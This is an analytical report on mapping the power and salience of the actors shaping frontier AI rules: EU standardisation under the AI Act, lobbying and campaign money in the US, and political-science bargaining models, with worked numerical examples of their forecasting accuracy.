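The row for standards bodies should stay blank on the eight objectives. These bodies have no evident view on whether Europe should license models, for example, and a coder who scored them from the text of a standard would be recording the views of the committee's members.

The standards now in progress cover high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. The Commission's request doesn't extend to general-purpose models, whose developers can rely on the Code of Practice until a harmonised standard exists. JTC 21 is still the best available guide to how a frontier standard would be developed, because the Act provides for such a standard and the procedure would be the same.

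The international counterpart is SC 42, a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). Its members are national standards bodies with one vote each, and companies take part through their national delegations. CEN-CENELEC can adopt SC 42's texts, so a company that shapes them has a second chance to influence European standards. But the Commission doesn't always accept these texts. It ruled out ISO/IEC 42001, the international standard on managing AI, because the standard treats risk as a risk to the organisation, while in the AI Act risk means risk to people's health, safety and rights.

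Despite its name, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation belongs in the Commerce Department's row, not with the standards bodies. It is a government office inside NIST, with staff but no voting members. It writes voluntary guidance and tests models. When the Commerce Department renamed it in June 2025, the department also told it to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology.

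### How a draft becomes close to binding

Once the Commission has requested a standard, experts in a working group draft it by consensus, which means that no important group keeps up a serious objection to the end, though some members may still disagree. Experts rarely vote at this stage. Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, who took part for a long time, told Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, that drafting often starts with an empty page and a call for contributions. "Those who already have a policy can set the frame," Shrishak said, and large companies have internal policies ready to submit.

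The draft then goes to a public enquiry. Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* describes the enquiry on the quality management standard, which ran from 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026. National bodies had 12 weeks to vote and comment, and 17 partner and liaison organisations could also comment. Under the normal rules, the national bodies then hold a formal vote before the standard is ratified.

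At this point the standard is only a technical document. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, officials review the text, and if it reflects the law, they publish a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. The presumption of compliance then applies to the parts of the Act that the standard covers. Parliament and the member states can still object, and the Commission can withdraw the reference.

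Suppose a firm with 30 employees sells software that ranks job applicants. The Act requires the risks left after the firm's safety measures to be "acceptable", but doesn't specify how much risk that is. If the firm follows a standard, it can point to the steps it took. Otherwise, it has to build its own argument and hope the regulator agrees. The University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn* says most firms will find the incentive impractical to ignore, even though standards are voluntary.

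Following the steps doesn't guarantee a good result. Shrishak gives the example of a company that carries out every required check for bias and still sells a system that discriminates. This problem is more serious for the AI Act than for older product laws, because the Act is the first to use harmonised standards for fundamental rights as well as physical safety.

### Who is in the room

CEN-CENELEC doesn't publish a list of JTC 21's members, so outsiders have had to estimate its makeup. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) identified 143 people who mentioned their work on the committee online. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies 24, together 55%. Another 23 came from academia and think tanks, and 13 from civil society. Microsoft, IBM and Huawei each had four current employees in the group.

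The full committee is larger. More than 300 experts from 24 countries attended a plenary meeting in May 2025, and over 1,000 more people are in the national committees that follow the work, according to CADE's *European experts convene in Stavanger to harmonise AI standards*.

The European Commission's answers don't fit together well. In January 2025, its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) accepted that industry was still the majority and called this "a functional feature" of highly technical standards. Thirteen months later, its reply to the Ombudsman cited a committee questionnaire in which civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts. It also said it held no official statistics.

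The consultants may explain much of the difference. In Corporate Europe Observatory's sample, 65 people, or 45%, were from outside companies and consultancies. If the 24 consultants had called themselves independent, the figure would be 62%. Consultants don't have to disclose their clients, so nobody outside the committee can say which figure is more accurate.

A company with offices in several countries can join the standards body in each and so have experts in several delegations. One anonymous expert recalled hearing people from seven countries make very similar points before realising that "they all have the same line manager". In a process that relies on consensus, this makes one company's position look like broad agreement among seven countries.

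Civil society groups' main difficulty is staff time. The committee has five working groups, plus task groups, and the work takes years. The EU pays for some participation. Its grants for standards work on all subjects, from toys to AI, average €1.37 million a year for ANEC, which represents consumers, €833,000 for the environmental coalition ECOS and €366,000 for ETUC. ANEC has experts in all the working groups, while ECOS mostly observes. The Commission concedes that these organisations still struggle with the length and cost of the process.

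Two of the Commission's replies to the charge of industry dominance are fairly strong. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms, convenes the group that writes the standards on risk and quality management, so large companies don't hold every important post. The Commission also reviews each text before citing it. Seven of its officials follow the committee without a vote, and a review of all the drafts in February 2025 found problems with their level of detail and scope.

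Corporate Europe Observatory also wanted the Commission to apply the conflict-of-interest rules that cover its own expert groups. The Commission answered that these rules would exclude every company that provides AI systems. That is a good argument against banning those companies, but not against requiring consultants to name their clients, which would exclude nobody.

Unions also object that some subjects shouldn't be in a standard at all. The EESC, the EU's advisory body of employers, unions and civil society, agrees. Its *A strategic standardisation for a stronger Single Market* insists that standards must not regulate workers' rights or collective bargaining. Part of ETUC's job on the committee is therefore to keep such subjects out of the text, which a count of its successful amendments would miss.

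The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, decided the complaint on 25 November 2026. The European Ombudsman's *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026) found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission's review of standards was meaningful. But Anjinho suggested ways for the Commission to press standards bodies to be more open. The decision leaves the membership list private for now.

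### Late standards and the power to delay

The Commission first asked for the AI standards in May 2023, more than a year before the Act became law.

| Date | What happened |
| --- | --- |
| April 2025 | CEN-CENELEC said the standards, due in August 2025, would be ready in 2026 |
| October 2025 | CEN-CENELEC adopted emergency measures to finish by the end of 2026 |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposed linking the start of the high-risk rules to the availability of standards and other support |
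| May 2026 | The draft standard on risk management went to public enquiry |
| July 2026 | CEN-CENELEC published the first standard, on quality management |
| 14 October 2026 | The quality management standard took legal effect |

Euronews (2025) reported the first delay, and Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes* gives the date the standard took legal effect. The first usable standard therefore arrived 14 months after the whole set was due.

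Who gains from delaying a standard depends on what happens if it isn't ready. When the high-risk rules had a fixed starting date of August 2026, late standards mainly hurt companies, which would have had to comply without an official method. ETUC's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) explains that, under the Commission's proposal, providers would have to apply the high-risk rules only once support for complying with them was in place. A faction that could hold up consensus in a working group could then also hold up part of the law, without winning an argument or casting a vote. The Commission could break the deadlock by writing its own specifications, but in February 2026 it said it wasn't planning to.

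Parliament and the Council eventually passed an amendment that postponed the high-risk duties, and the Act will now take full effect in 2028. Companies got the extra time whether or not any of them had tried to slow the committee down.

There is no good evidence that any company caused the delay. Smith, who chairs an AI standards consortium, blames the complexity of the work, a tight timetable, limited resources and the need for consensus in an unusually large committee. Many companies wanted the standards quickly. For *“Simplifying” European AI Regulation* (2025), Hacker, Kilian and Costas interviewed companies and civil society groups that autumn and found that both wanted timely guidance and harmonised standards. The delay helped the companies that wanted weaker or later rules, but that does not show that they caused it.

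Hurrying also shifts power toward experts whose employers pay them to attend. To catch up, CEN-CENELEC had a small group of already active experts finish six of the most delayed drafts, according to its *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025). Experts who are paid to attend are the most likely to be active already. Smith reports heated disputes in those months over working methods and participation rules.

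More delay is likely. The quality management standard took about nine months from the start of its public enquiry to publication, and nearly three more to gain legal effect. CEN-CENELEC's *AI Risk Management* (2026) shows the risk management standard entering its enquiry in May 2026. At the same speed, CEN-CENELEC would publish it around February 2027, and it would gain legal effect in about May.

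## Measuring each actor's power and how much it cares

The map needs a broad definition of power, because a faction that can hold up a European standard has some power over the AI Act without having a vote on it. *The relative power of the institutions* (Thomson, 2011) starts from Max Weber's definition, in which power is the potential to get your way in a collective decision even when others resist. Robert Dahl defined power more narrowly, as getting another actor to do something it otherwise wouldn't. Weber's definition suits forecasting better because an actor can win without changing anyone's mind. The Council and the Parliament, for example, can pass a law that the Commission dislikes.

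Power over frontier AI rules comes mainly from formal votes, money, knowledge and the ability to withhold something others need. Few actors are strong in all four, so a coder should assess each source separately before choosing a range for an actor's power.

### Formal votes

Votes are the easiest source of power to measure because the rules are public. A law fails in the EU's Council if 13 of the 27 states decline to support it, or if at least four states with more than 35% of the population do. The four-state minimum means three large countries can't block a law alone, which mattered for France, Germany and Italy in the AI Act talks. An abstention counts as a vote against, according to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*. A government can therefore obstruct a law without openly opposing it, so a coder should treat its abstention as a no.

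Opponents of a bill in the US Senate can usually force two 60-vote tests, one on whether to take up the bill and one on the bill itself. Newsroom America's *Democrats Win House and Senate, Handing Trump a Congressional Check* (2026) reported 53 Senate seats and 220 House seats for the Democrats on the morning after the November midterms, with some races undecided. With those numbers, a united Democratic party would need seven Republican senators to reach 60 votes and end debate. To override a veto, it would need 14 Republican senators and 70 Republican representatives.

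Seat counts can still mislead about who matters. *Voting Power* (Napel, 2017) describes a council whose three members hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes and decide by simple majority. Any two of them can pass a proposal and nobody can pass one alone, so the member with 15% has as much formal power as the member with 48%.

The Shapley-Shubik index turns this into a number using every order in which members could join, one at a time, in support of a proposal. In each order, the member whose votes first bring the total up to the threshold is pivotal. A member's score is the share of orders in which that member is pivotal. Members A, B and C hold 48%, 37% and 15% of the votes. The last column shows what happens if a proposal needs 60%, as in the Senate.

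| Order of joining | Pivotal member, simple majority | Pivotal member, 60% needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A, B, C | B | B |
| A, C, B | C | C |
| B, A, C | A | A |
| B, C, A | C | A |
| C, A, B | A | A |
| C, B, A | B | A |
| **Index** | A 1/3, B 1/3, C 1/3 | A 2/3, B 1/6, C 1/6 |

The higher threshold doubles A's score and halves the other two, although nobody has gained or lost a vote.

The index can mislead because it treats every joining order as equally likely. A rival measure, the Penrose-Banzhaf index, treats every coalition as equally likely. Suppose A and B are hostile parties that never vote together. Under simple majority each needs C, so C decides every vote, but C's score is still one third. Garrett and Tsebelis (1999) made this objection in *Why Resist the Temptation to Apply Power Indices to the European Union?* and also argued that no index can capture the advantage of writing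 the proposal. Napel defends the indices as a way of comparing voting rules, but concedes that they may help little in predicting a particular vote.

There is also evidence against the Penrose-Banzhaf index's assumption that people vote at random. If they did, a single vote would be 10 times less likely to be decisive in a district 100 times larger. Gelman, Katz and Bafumi (2004), in *Standard Voting Power Indexes Do Not Work*, found in US and European elections that the chance is roughly inversely proportional to district size, so the vote would be about 100 times less likely to be decisive. The Shapley-Shubik index fits this finding better, since its assumptions allow for voters who think alike.

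### Money

Amazon, Apple, Google, Meta and Microsoft together spent more than €35 million to influence EU technology rules in 2025, according to SOMO's *Innovation or irrelevance*, a critical account by a Dutch research group. The total covers competition and advertising law as well as AI. In the first half of that year, large technology companies met senior Commission staff more than once per working day on average, and AI was the most common subject.

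It is much harder to tell what the money achieved. The companies fought the Digital Markets Act, the EU's 2022 competition law for large platforms. The EU passed it anyway, but the law requires platforms to open up their app stores, and legislators made exceptions to that rule, as Apple wanted. SOMO attributes these exceptions to the lobbying, which may be right, but legislators could have had their own reasons.

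Some of the money also pays for groups that make one actor look like many. During those negotiations, the Connected Commerce Council sent members of the Parliament voting recommendations on behalf of a list of small firms. Google had paid for the group's EU work, and most of the firms didn't remember signing when journalists contacted them. A coder should not increase the map's total power for a group like this.

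The 2026 midterms are a useful test because there was AI money on both sides. Leading the Future, a network of super PACs backed by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and Andreessen Horowitz, started with $100 million (Fortune, 2025). It had entered nearly 30 races by June 2026, according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026). Its main rival, Public First, supports candidates who favour AI safety rules and has received money from Anthropic.

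Sledge's *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (2026) tracked both networks for The Intercept. According to a summary of the findings in Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026), the networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. Of that, $21.3 million was for or against Alex Bores, who had written an AI safety bill in the New York legislature and lost his race for Congress. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and still held $34 million.

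Most of the Republicans the industry side backed in November then lost, including its biggest general-election bet, as Stan (2026) reported in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*. White (2026), in *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*, counted AI and cryptocurrency money together and found that their side lost nine of the 12 competitive races called by the next morning. It had spent $74.7 million on the losing campaigns and $28.3 million on the winning ones. Much of that money probably came from crypto, because a week before the election AI groups had put little into contested races.

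Win rates are a poor measure of power. Early in the year, Leading the Future's conservative affiliate had several primary wins, but Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* noted that two of its candidates had won outright in races that were never close. In November, a national swing to the Democrats defeated Republicans whether or not they had AI money. The $34 million could still influence a legislator who is afraid of becoming the next Bores. But according to Bores, who spoke to The Intercept, the money made AI a more prominent issue, which an industry trying to avoid regulation would not want. Campaign money deserves some weight in the map, but much less than the sums suggest.

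### Knowledge

Officials writing rules for a technology they don't build need someone to explain it. In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six Senate hearings on AI oversight from 2023 and 2024. Leach counts industry representatives as ten of 16 participants but also reports that 21 people testified, so industry's share was between 48% and 63%.

Leach argues that senators absorbed the industry's way of thinking, but the examples vary in strength. Senator Cory Booker and Nvidia's William Dally both said the AI genie was out of the bottle, but Booker said it at the first hearing and Dally at the third, so Booker can't have got it from Dally. Curing cancer is a stronger example. Sam Altman told the first hearing that OpenAI hoped its tools would one day help to do it, but that current systems couldn't. At the second, Senator Richard Blumenthal listed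 it among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that qualification.

The EU's early AI policy had a similar imbalance. By SOMO's count, 37 of the 56 members of the expert group the Commission set up in 2018 represented the technology industry.

Seats show who had the opportunity to persuade, and a coder can find out who succeeded by tracing wording. For example, the coder could compare Anthropic's October draft bill with the next text that Congress considers and count only the surviving provisions whose wording first appeared in the company's draft. Developers' influence also depends on whether officials have another source of information. The testing institutes in Britain and the United States make officials there less dependent on what developers tell them.

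### The ability to withhold

In May 2023 Altman said that OpenAI might stop operating in the EU if it couldn't comply with the AI Act, but took it back within days. Meta went further in July 2024, announcing that it would not release its next multimodal models in the EU and blaming an unpredictable regulatory environment.

How believable such a threat is depends on what it would cost the company to carry out. Suppose a developer makes €2 billion a year in profit in the EU, and a new rule would cost it €100 million a year. Leaving for six months would lose it €1 billion, as much as ten years of compliance, so regulators can ignore a threat to leave. Delaying one product that brings in €50 million would cost little enough for the threat to be believable. Larger threats become more believable if the company expects other countries to copy the rule, because the rule would then cost it much more.

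Substitutes also weaken the threat, because European customers who lose access to one model can often switch to another, including open models. Investment gives a company the most power before it chooses a data centre site, and much less once it has built there.

Governments can withhold things too. The Commission can bar a model from the European market, and the US Commerce Department can stop a chip shipment without waiting for Congress, though China has reduced the Department's power somewhat by building its own chip industry. The Trump administration has also helped American companies by threatening trade retaliation over EU technology laws, including the AI Act. That pressure belongs in the White House's row, even if the companies asked for it.

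### Why past outcomes can't supply the weights

Researchers have tried to work out who has power in the EU by looking at who got their way. For *Who has power in the EU?*, Thomson and Hosli (2006) surveyed a small group of practitioners, who disagreed widely about how much power each institution has. Some took a Council-centred view, in which the member states far outweigh the Commission and the Parliament, while others gave those two institutions much more power. Thomson and Hosli put each set of weights into a model that forecasts outcomes from actors' positions, then compared the forecasts with the known outcomes of 162 decisions. The Council-centred weights produced significantly more accurate forecasts.

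Golub (2020), in *Power in the European Union*, used the same 162 decisions, which date from before the EU's 2004 enlargement, and ran a computer search for the weights that gave the best forecasts. There were 17 actors, the 15 member states of the time plus the Commission and the Parliament, and each could have any weight from 0 to 100. The program starts with 100 sets of weights, drops those that give the worst forecasts, and recombines the rest with small random changes until the forecasts stop improving.

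Fifty-six of the decisions went through the procedure that the EU later used for the AI Act. With weights based on formal votes, forecasts for these decisions missed by an average of 27.3 points on a 100-point scale. Across the whole dataset, formal weights did no better than a plain average of positions, which ignores power. When Golub allowed any score within the range that practitioners had suggested, the average error for the 56 fell to 22.9 points. With no limits on the scores it fell to 19.4, but the scores that produced this result were hard to believe. Sweden got 100, Ireland 95 and Finland 83, while France, Germany, Italy and Britain got 0.

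The search also covered a group of 12 decisions, where it cut the error from 19.2 to 6.1 points. But it had 17 scores to adjust and only 12 results to match. Golub warns against reading much into this group.

Inferring each actor's power from the outcome the model is meant to explain is circular. Suppose a developer wants a testing rule at 20, a regulator wants 80, they care equally, and the law comes out at 60. A weighted average gives 60 if the regulator has twice the developer's power, since (20 × 1 + 80 × 2) ÷ 3 = 60. Had the law come out at 30, the same reasoning would give the developer five times the regulator's power. Some power ratio will exactly match any result between 20 and 80, so an exact fit is no evidence that the model works.

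An analyst can avoid this by estimating power from one set of decisions and forecasting a different set. Weights from before 2004 meet that condition for the AI Act, so the Council-centred finding is usable here, but they are old and may not carry over. In Golub's unrestricted results, Sweden was the strongest member state under qualified majority voting but had almost no power under unanimity. Too few frontier AI laws have been finished to estimate new weights and still leave some laws for testing, which is a good reason to use ranges.

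### Estimating salience

Salience, or how much an actor cares about an issue, is a little easier to measure than power because actors reveal it before a decision. Staff time is the best routine measure. US lobbying reports name the lobbyists and the bills they worked on, and the European Commission publishes which lobbyists its senior officials meet and what they discuss. Public statements are easier to count, but they take almost no effort to make, and companies write them partly for customers.

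The strongest evidence of how much an actor cares about an issue is what it gives up for it. Anthropic left a trade association over chip exports, so it must care fairly strongly about them.

The three measures might combine as follows for an invented company with ten policy staff. Four work on preemption and one on testing, which suggests a salience of 40 for preemption and 10 for testing. Of its 40 public statements in a year, 12 are about preemption and eight about testing, which suggests 30 and 20. In a negotiation, it accepts a testing rule 30 points stricter than it wanted in return for 20 points on preemption. It must therefore value a point on preemption at least 1.5 times as much as a point on testing, so its salience for testing should be at most two thirds of its salience for preemption, an upper limit of about 20 to 27. All three measures are consistent with a salience of 10 to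 20 for testing.

The measures can also disagree. A company that expects to win without a fight may assign nobody to an issue it cares about deeply. The coder should keep the low score, since salience here means effort, but revisit it if the company starts losing. Asking two or three people who watched the negotiations is a useful check, as long as they answer separately.

Public opinion enters the map through elected politicians, so giving voters their own row would count their influence twice. Voters' opinions about AI also need to be measured separately from how much priority they give it. Fortune (2026) cites a March NBC News poll in which 57% of voters thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits, and a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people in which AI had risen in importance faster than any other issue but still ranked only 29th of 39. A politician who read both would have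 a reason to sound worried about AI but little reason to spend much effort on it.

The midterms probably made AI more salient to politicians, though this is less clear for frontier safety than for other AI subjects. *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026) found that anger over data centres had shaped key races, but none of the eight objectives covers data centres. In July, Axios judged that candidates weren't clearly winning or losing on AI alone (*Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*, 2026). Raising salience modestly for members of Congress, perhaps by 10 points on testing, seems about right.

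### Power ranges for the main actors

In each group, 100 is the most power any actor in that group could plausibly have, so scores from different groups aren't comparable. The scores for individual governments divide up the Council's power, so adding them to the Council's score would count the same power twice.

| Group | Actor | Power | Basis |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU legislation | Council | 65–100 | Practitioners' estimates, in Golub |
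| EU legislation | European Parliament | 45–80 | The same estimates, with the top lowered to fit Thomson and Hosli |
| EU legislation | European Commission | 20–60 | As for the Parliament |
| EU legislation | Largest AI developers, together | 10–35 | Lobbying, expertise, threats to withhold products |
| EU legislation | Civil society groups, together | 5–20 | Fewer staff and less access |
| Inside the Council | France and Germany, each | 45–100 | Practitioners' estimates for the 15-member EU |
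| Inside the Council | Italy | 30–90 | The same estimates |
| Acts of Congress, 2027 | President | 70–100 | Veto; control of agencies |
| Acts of Congress, 2027 | House majority | 60–90 | Sets the House agenda |
| Acts of Congress, 2027 | Senate majority | 60–90 | Sets the Senate agenda but lacks 60 votes |
| Acts of Congress, 2027 | Senate minority | 50–85 | Can block most bills with 41 votes |
| Acts of Congress, 2027 | Largest AI developers, together | 15–45 | Lobbying, draft bills, campaign money |
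| Acts of Congress, 2027 | Pro-safety groups, together | 5–25 | Campaign money, expertise |
| US chip export rules | Commerce Department | 70–100 | Issues the rules and licences |
| US chip export rules | Nvidia | 15–45 | Makes the chips; lobbying |

Only the ranges for the EU institutions and governments start from a survey. The others are judgements, and a reader who disagrees with one can change it and see whether the forecast changes. Developers should also get less than their full range on any objective where they are split, such as chips, because much of their money and expertise then cancels out.

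No weight can fully represent a veto, so an analyst has to check vetoes separately from the average.

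## Calculating an outcome, a coalition or a stalemate

Once every actor has a position, a salience and a range for its power, the quickest forecast is an average. The weighted mean model counts each position in proportion to power times salience:

outcome = sum of (power × salience × position) ÷ sum of (power × salience)

The weighted median uses the same weights, power times salience. The analyst lines the actors up by position, adds up their weights from one end, and stops at the actor who takes the running total past half. That actor's position is the forecast. The median suits a majority vote, while the mean suits a negotiation in which everybody gives some ground. If voters prefer outcomes close to their own position, the median position beats any alternative in a two-way vote.

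### Ten governments and a car emission standard

In 1994 the political scientist Bruce Bueno de Mesquita published data on a dispute among ten European governments about when emission standards should start to apply to medium-sized cars. *Unravelling Bueno de Mesquita's Group Decision Model*, by Scholz, Calbert and Smith, reprints the figures, which give each government's position in years of delay.

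| State | Position | Power | Salience | Power × salience | Running total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | 4 | 0.16 | 80 | 12.8 | 12.8 |
| Netherlands | 4 | 0.08 | 80 | 6.4 | 19.2 |
| Denmark | 4 | 0.05 | 100 | 5.0 | 24.2 |
| Luxembourg | 4 | 0.03 | 20 | 0.6 | 24.8 |
| Greece | 7 | 0.08 | 70 | 5.6 | 30.4 |
| Belgium | 7 | 0.08 | 40 | 3.2 | 33.6 |
| Ireland | 7 | 0.05 | 10 | 0.5 | 34.1 |
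| United Kingdom | 10 | 0.16 | 90 | 14.4 | 48.5 |
| France | 10 | 0.16 | 60 | 9.6 | 58.1 |
| Italy | 10 | 0.16 | 60 | 9.6 | 67.7 |

Half of 67.7 is 33.85, and the running total passes it at Ireland, which barely cared about the issue, so the median is 7 years. The weights multiplied by their positions add up to 500.3, so the mean is 500.3 ÷ 67.7, or 7.4 years.

If Greece's salience is 60 instead of 70, the total falls to 66.9 and half of it to 33.45. The states at 4 and 7 years then add up to only 33.3, so the median jumps to 10 years, while the mean moves by about two days. No coder can reliably tell a salience of 70 from one of 60, so a weighted median is only worth reporting along with how close the running total came to half.

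The governments settled on 8.833 years. The mean was about 1.4 years too early and the median 1.8. Bueno de Mesquita's model forecast 8.35 years, or 9.05 if the governments were willing to prolong the talks a little.

### When actors challenge each other

That model is the challenge model, which Bueno de Mesquita calls the expected utility model. It uses the same three inputs but lets positions change, one pair of actors at a time:

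1. Actor A compares challenging actor B with leaving B alone.
2. If A leaves B alone, B may stay put, or it may drift towards the weighted median, which can help or hurt A.
3. If A challenges, B either gives in or resists, and the more B cares, the likelier it is to resist. If B resists, A's chance of winning depends on how many other actors are closer to A than to B, how much closer they are, and their power and salience.
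4. B makes the same comparison about A, and the two results determine what happens between them.
5. Each actor picks one of the offers it has received, normally the one that moves it least. Everyone's position is updated and the next round begins.

With salience written as a fraction, the two values that A compares are:

challenge = B's salience × [chance of winning × gain from winning − chance of losing × loss from losing] + (1 − B's salience) × gain from winning

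no challenge = chance that B drifts × gain or loss from the drift

Actor A challenges if the first value is larger. If both actors expect to gain from a challenge, the result is open conflict. If neither does, there is a standoff. If only one does, the other actor changes its position. It moves part of the way if its expected loss is smaller than the challenger's expected gain, and all the way if its loss is larger.

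This simplified example, with Germany and Britain, counts payoffs in years and leaves out the model's adjustment for each actor's attitude to risk. The states at 7 years are equally far from both countries and don't take sides. Germany's camp has a weight of 24.8 and Britain's 33.6, so Germany's chance of winning is 0.425. Either country gains six years if it wins and loses six if it doesn't. For Germany, a challenge is worth 0.9 × (0.425 × 6 − 0.575 × 6) + 0.1 × 6, or about −0.2. For Britain, it is worth about 1.9.

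If Germany and Britain leave each other alone, each might see the other drift to the median of 7 years, a gain of three. Bueno de Mesquita sets the chance of this at one half when there is no better information, so leaving the other side alone is worth 1.5. Germany's expected gain from challenging Britain is then −1.7, and Britain's from challenging Germany is +0.4. Germany expects to lose more than Britain expects to gain, so it gives in and moves six years, to 10. If the chance of drift is zero, the expected gains are −0.2 for Germany and +1.9 for Britain, and Germany moves only about 11% of the way, or eight months. The predicted outcome therefore depends heavily on the chance of drift, which nobody measured.

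Scholz and colleagues, who work for Australia's defence research agency, had the same problem with the full model. The code isn't public, so they rebuilt the model from Bueno de Mesquita's papers. They matched the 1994 results for Belgium and France, but two countries' relations with the Netherlands changed type when they altered the chance of drift. The forecast didn't settle either. Over eight rounds the median went from 8.4 years to 9.9, stayed there until the fifth round, and then went to 7.4, 8.8 and 9.6. An analyst could get almost any answer in that range by choosing when to stop. They also failed to reproduce a second published example.

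The challenge model predicts a coalition when several actors end up at nearby positions after a few rounds. If every pair of actors were in a standoff, no positions would change, but that isn't a stalemate in the sense used for the map, because a majority might still be able to pass a law.

Bueno de Mesquita later replaced this model with a more elaborate one, described in *A New Model for Predicting Policy Choices* (2011). Actors can propose compromises, and they don't know whether their opponents will fight or give in. They start by giving each possibility a 50% chance and update those estimates as the rounds go on. The model also needs a fourth input, resolve, which runs from 0 for an actor that would rather fail than compromise to 100 for one that would accept any deal.

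### Bargaining against the reversion point

Neither average accounts for what happens if the talks fail. Schneider, Steunenberg and Widgrén (2006) divide the models applied to EU decisions into two families. Procedural models follow the formal rules about who proposes and who can refuse, while bargaining models focus on the informal deals made before the vote. Many models in both families include a reversion point, the outcome if there is no agreement.

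In the simplest procedural model, one actor makes a take-it-or-leave-it offer to another that has a veto. The veto player accepts anything at least as close to its own position as the reversion point is, so the furthest it will go is:

limit = reversion point + 2 × (veto player's position − reversion point)

The proposer gets its own position if that is within the limit, and otherwise gets the limit. In the earlier invented example of a testing law, the reversion point was 20 and the president was at 40, so the limit is 60. If the Senate, at 70, writes the final text, the law comes out at 60. If the House writes it, the law comes out at the House's position of 50.

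The reversion point matters as much as the president's opinion. If it is 0, the president would accept anything up to 80. If it is 35, perhaps because several states have passed testing laws, he would accept nothing above 45, since he already has most of what he wants. If it is 50, the president wants a weaker rule and the Senate a stronger one, so the result is a stalemate.

The best-known bargaining model is the Nash bargaining solution. The solution is the outcome that maximizes the product of the actors' gains over the reversion point. An actor's gain is commonly measured as the fall in the squared distance from its position. With the president at 40, the Senate at 70 and the reversion point at 20, and leaving out the House, the solution is 45. The president gains 20² − 5² = 375 and the Senate gains 50² − 25² = 1,875. The solution is closer to the president than the midpoint of 55 because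 he loses less if the talks fail.

This may be why the car standard came later than the averages suggested. Without a deal there would have been no new standard, which would have hurt the states that wanted one in four years much more than those that wanted one in ten. If failure counts as a 15-year delay, Nash bargaining between a state that wants four years and one that wants ten gives 8.83 years, almost exactly the real outcome. The direction of the effect is believable, but the close match is luck, because the 15 is an invented figure. A 12-year delay gives 9.4 years, and a 30-year delay gives 7.8.

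### Vetoes, majorities and coalitions

When several actors have vetoes, the weighted mean works as a forecast only if it falls within the range that all of them would accept. If it falls outside that range, the forecast should move to the nearest point inside. If no such range exists, the forecast is a stalemate.

The voting rule determines which state's range of acceptable outcomes limits the result. Suppose five states with equal votes are at 10, 30, 50, 60 and 90, and the reversion point is 0. Their mean is 48. If four votes are enough, the others can outvote the state at 10. The state at 30 then sets the limit, and it accepts anything up to 60, so 48 can pass. If the decision must be unanimous, the forecast falls to 20, the most the state at 10 will accept.

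Knowing the range of acceptable deals isn't enough to predict who will join forces. In *Does Implicit Voting Matter?*, Garcia Perez de Leon (2011) proposes a way to predict this among EU ministers, who rarely vote but know roughly who could outvote whom. In the model, each group with enough votes to win offers a compromise, which is the weighted mean of its members' positions. A member weighs how close the compromise is to its own position against the concessions the other members will demand. The model predicts that the winning group will be the one whose members are closest to their shared compromise.

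Garcia Perez de Leon applies this to an EU directive on the size of buses. The governments disagreed about the maximum length and which turning rules to use. Germany, France, Italy and three others wanted a limit of 12 metres and the United Nations' turning rules. Belgium, Spain and three others wanted the same turning rules but a limit of 13.5 metres. The European Parliament, whose consent the law needed, also wanted 13.5 metres but preferred the EU's looser turning rules. Denmark agreed with the Parliament, and Britain's position was close. Only the Netherlands wanted no change.

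The Parliament could have formed a winning group with Denmark, Britain and enough other states, whose compromise would have been closer to its own position. The model predicts that it would instead join most of the states in the two larger camps, because including two outliers would have required larger concessions from everyone. The model scores each group by adding a penalty for concessions to the distance from the compromise, so a lower score is better. The Parliament scores 3.86 in the predicted group and 5.57 in the other.

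Across 111 EU issues, this model's forecasts missed by an average of 26.2 points on a 100-point scale, compared with 25.6 for the weighted mean. The model adds little to a forecast of the outcome, but unlike the mean, it lists the members of a coalition.

### How accurate the forecasts have been

The new model did best in Bueno de Mesquita's comparison on nine EU issues for which experts had scored resolve, shown in the first column of results below. The other two columns come from a larger set of 162 EU issues. Every actor has equal power in all three columns.

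| Method | Average miss, nine issues | Average miss, 162 issues | Median miss, 162 issues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New model | 8.9 | 22.8 | 12.7 |
| Weighted mean | 11.8 | 22.5 | 14.4 |
| Old challenge model | 21.5 | 30.2 | 20.5 |
| Median position | 29.4 | 28.2 | 20.0 |

Nine issues is a very small sample, and the new model's lead depends on the resolve scores. When Bueno de Mesquita gave every actor a resolve of 50, the model's average error on the same nine issues rose from 8.9 to 22.2. The larger set had no resolve scores, so every actor got 50 there too. For frontier AI rules, it would make sense to record both what each actor asks for and what it would settle for.

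The new model and the weighted mean are tied on the 162 issues. The 0.3-point gap between them is not meaningful, because about three quarters of the recorded outcomes are multiples of ten, which suggests rough coding. Achen's *Evaluating political decision-making models* (2009) compared a range of models on these issues and, according to Bueno de Mesquita, found that the weighted mean did at least as well as all the more complex ones. Weighting the actors by a voting power index made the mean slightly worse, at 23.7. Schneider, Finke and Bailer's later version of Nash bargaining, which takes salience into account, did better than any of them, at 19.5.

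Bueno de Mesquita argues that the EU is a poor test for models of conflict, because its members meet constantly and trade favours. The results support this a little. On 37 issues with no existing policy, where hard bargaining was more likely, the new model missed by 16.9 points and the weighted mean by 19.4.

None of these figures is impressive. If outcomes were spread evenly from 0 to 100, always guessing 50 would miss by 25 points on average. Real outcomes probably weren't spread evenly, so this is only a rough benchmark. The typical miss is smaller than the average one because a few very bad forecasts raise the average.

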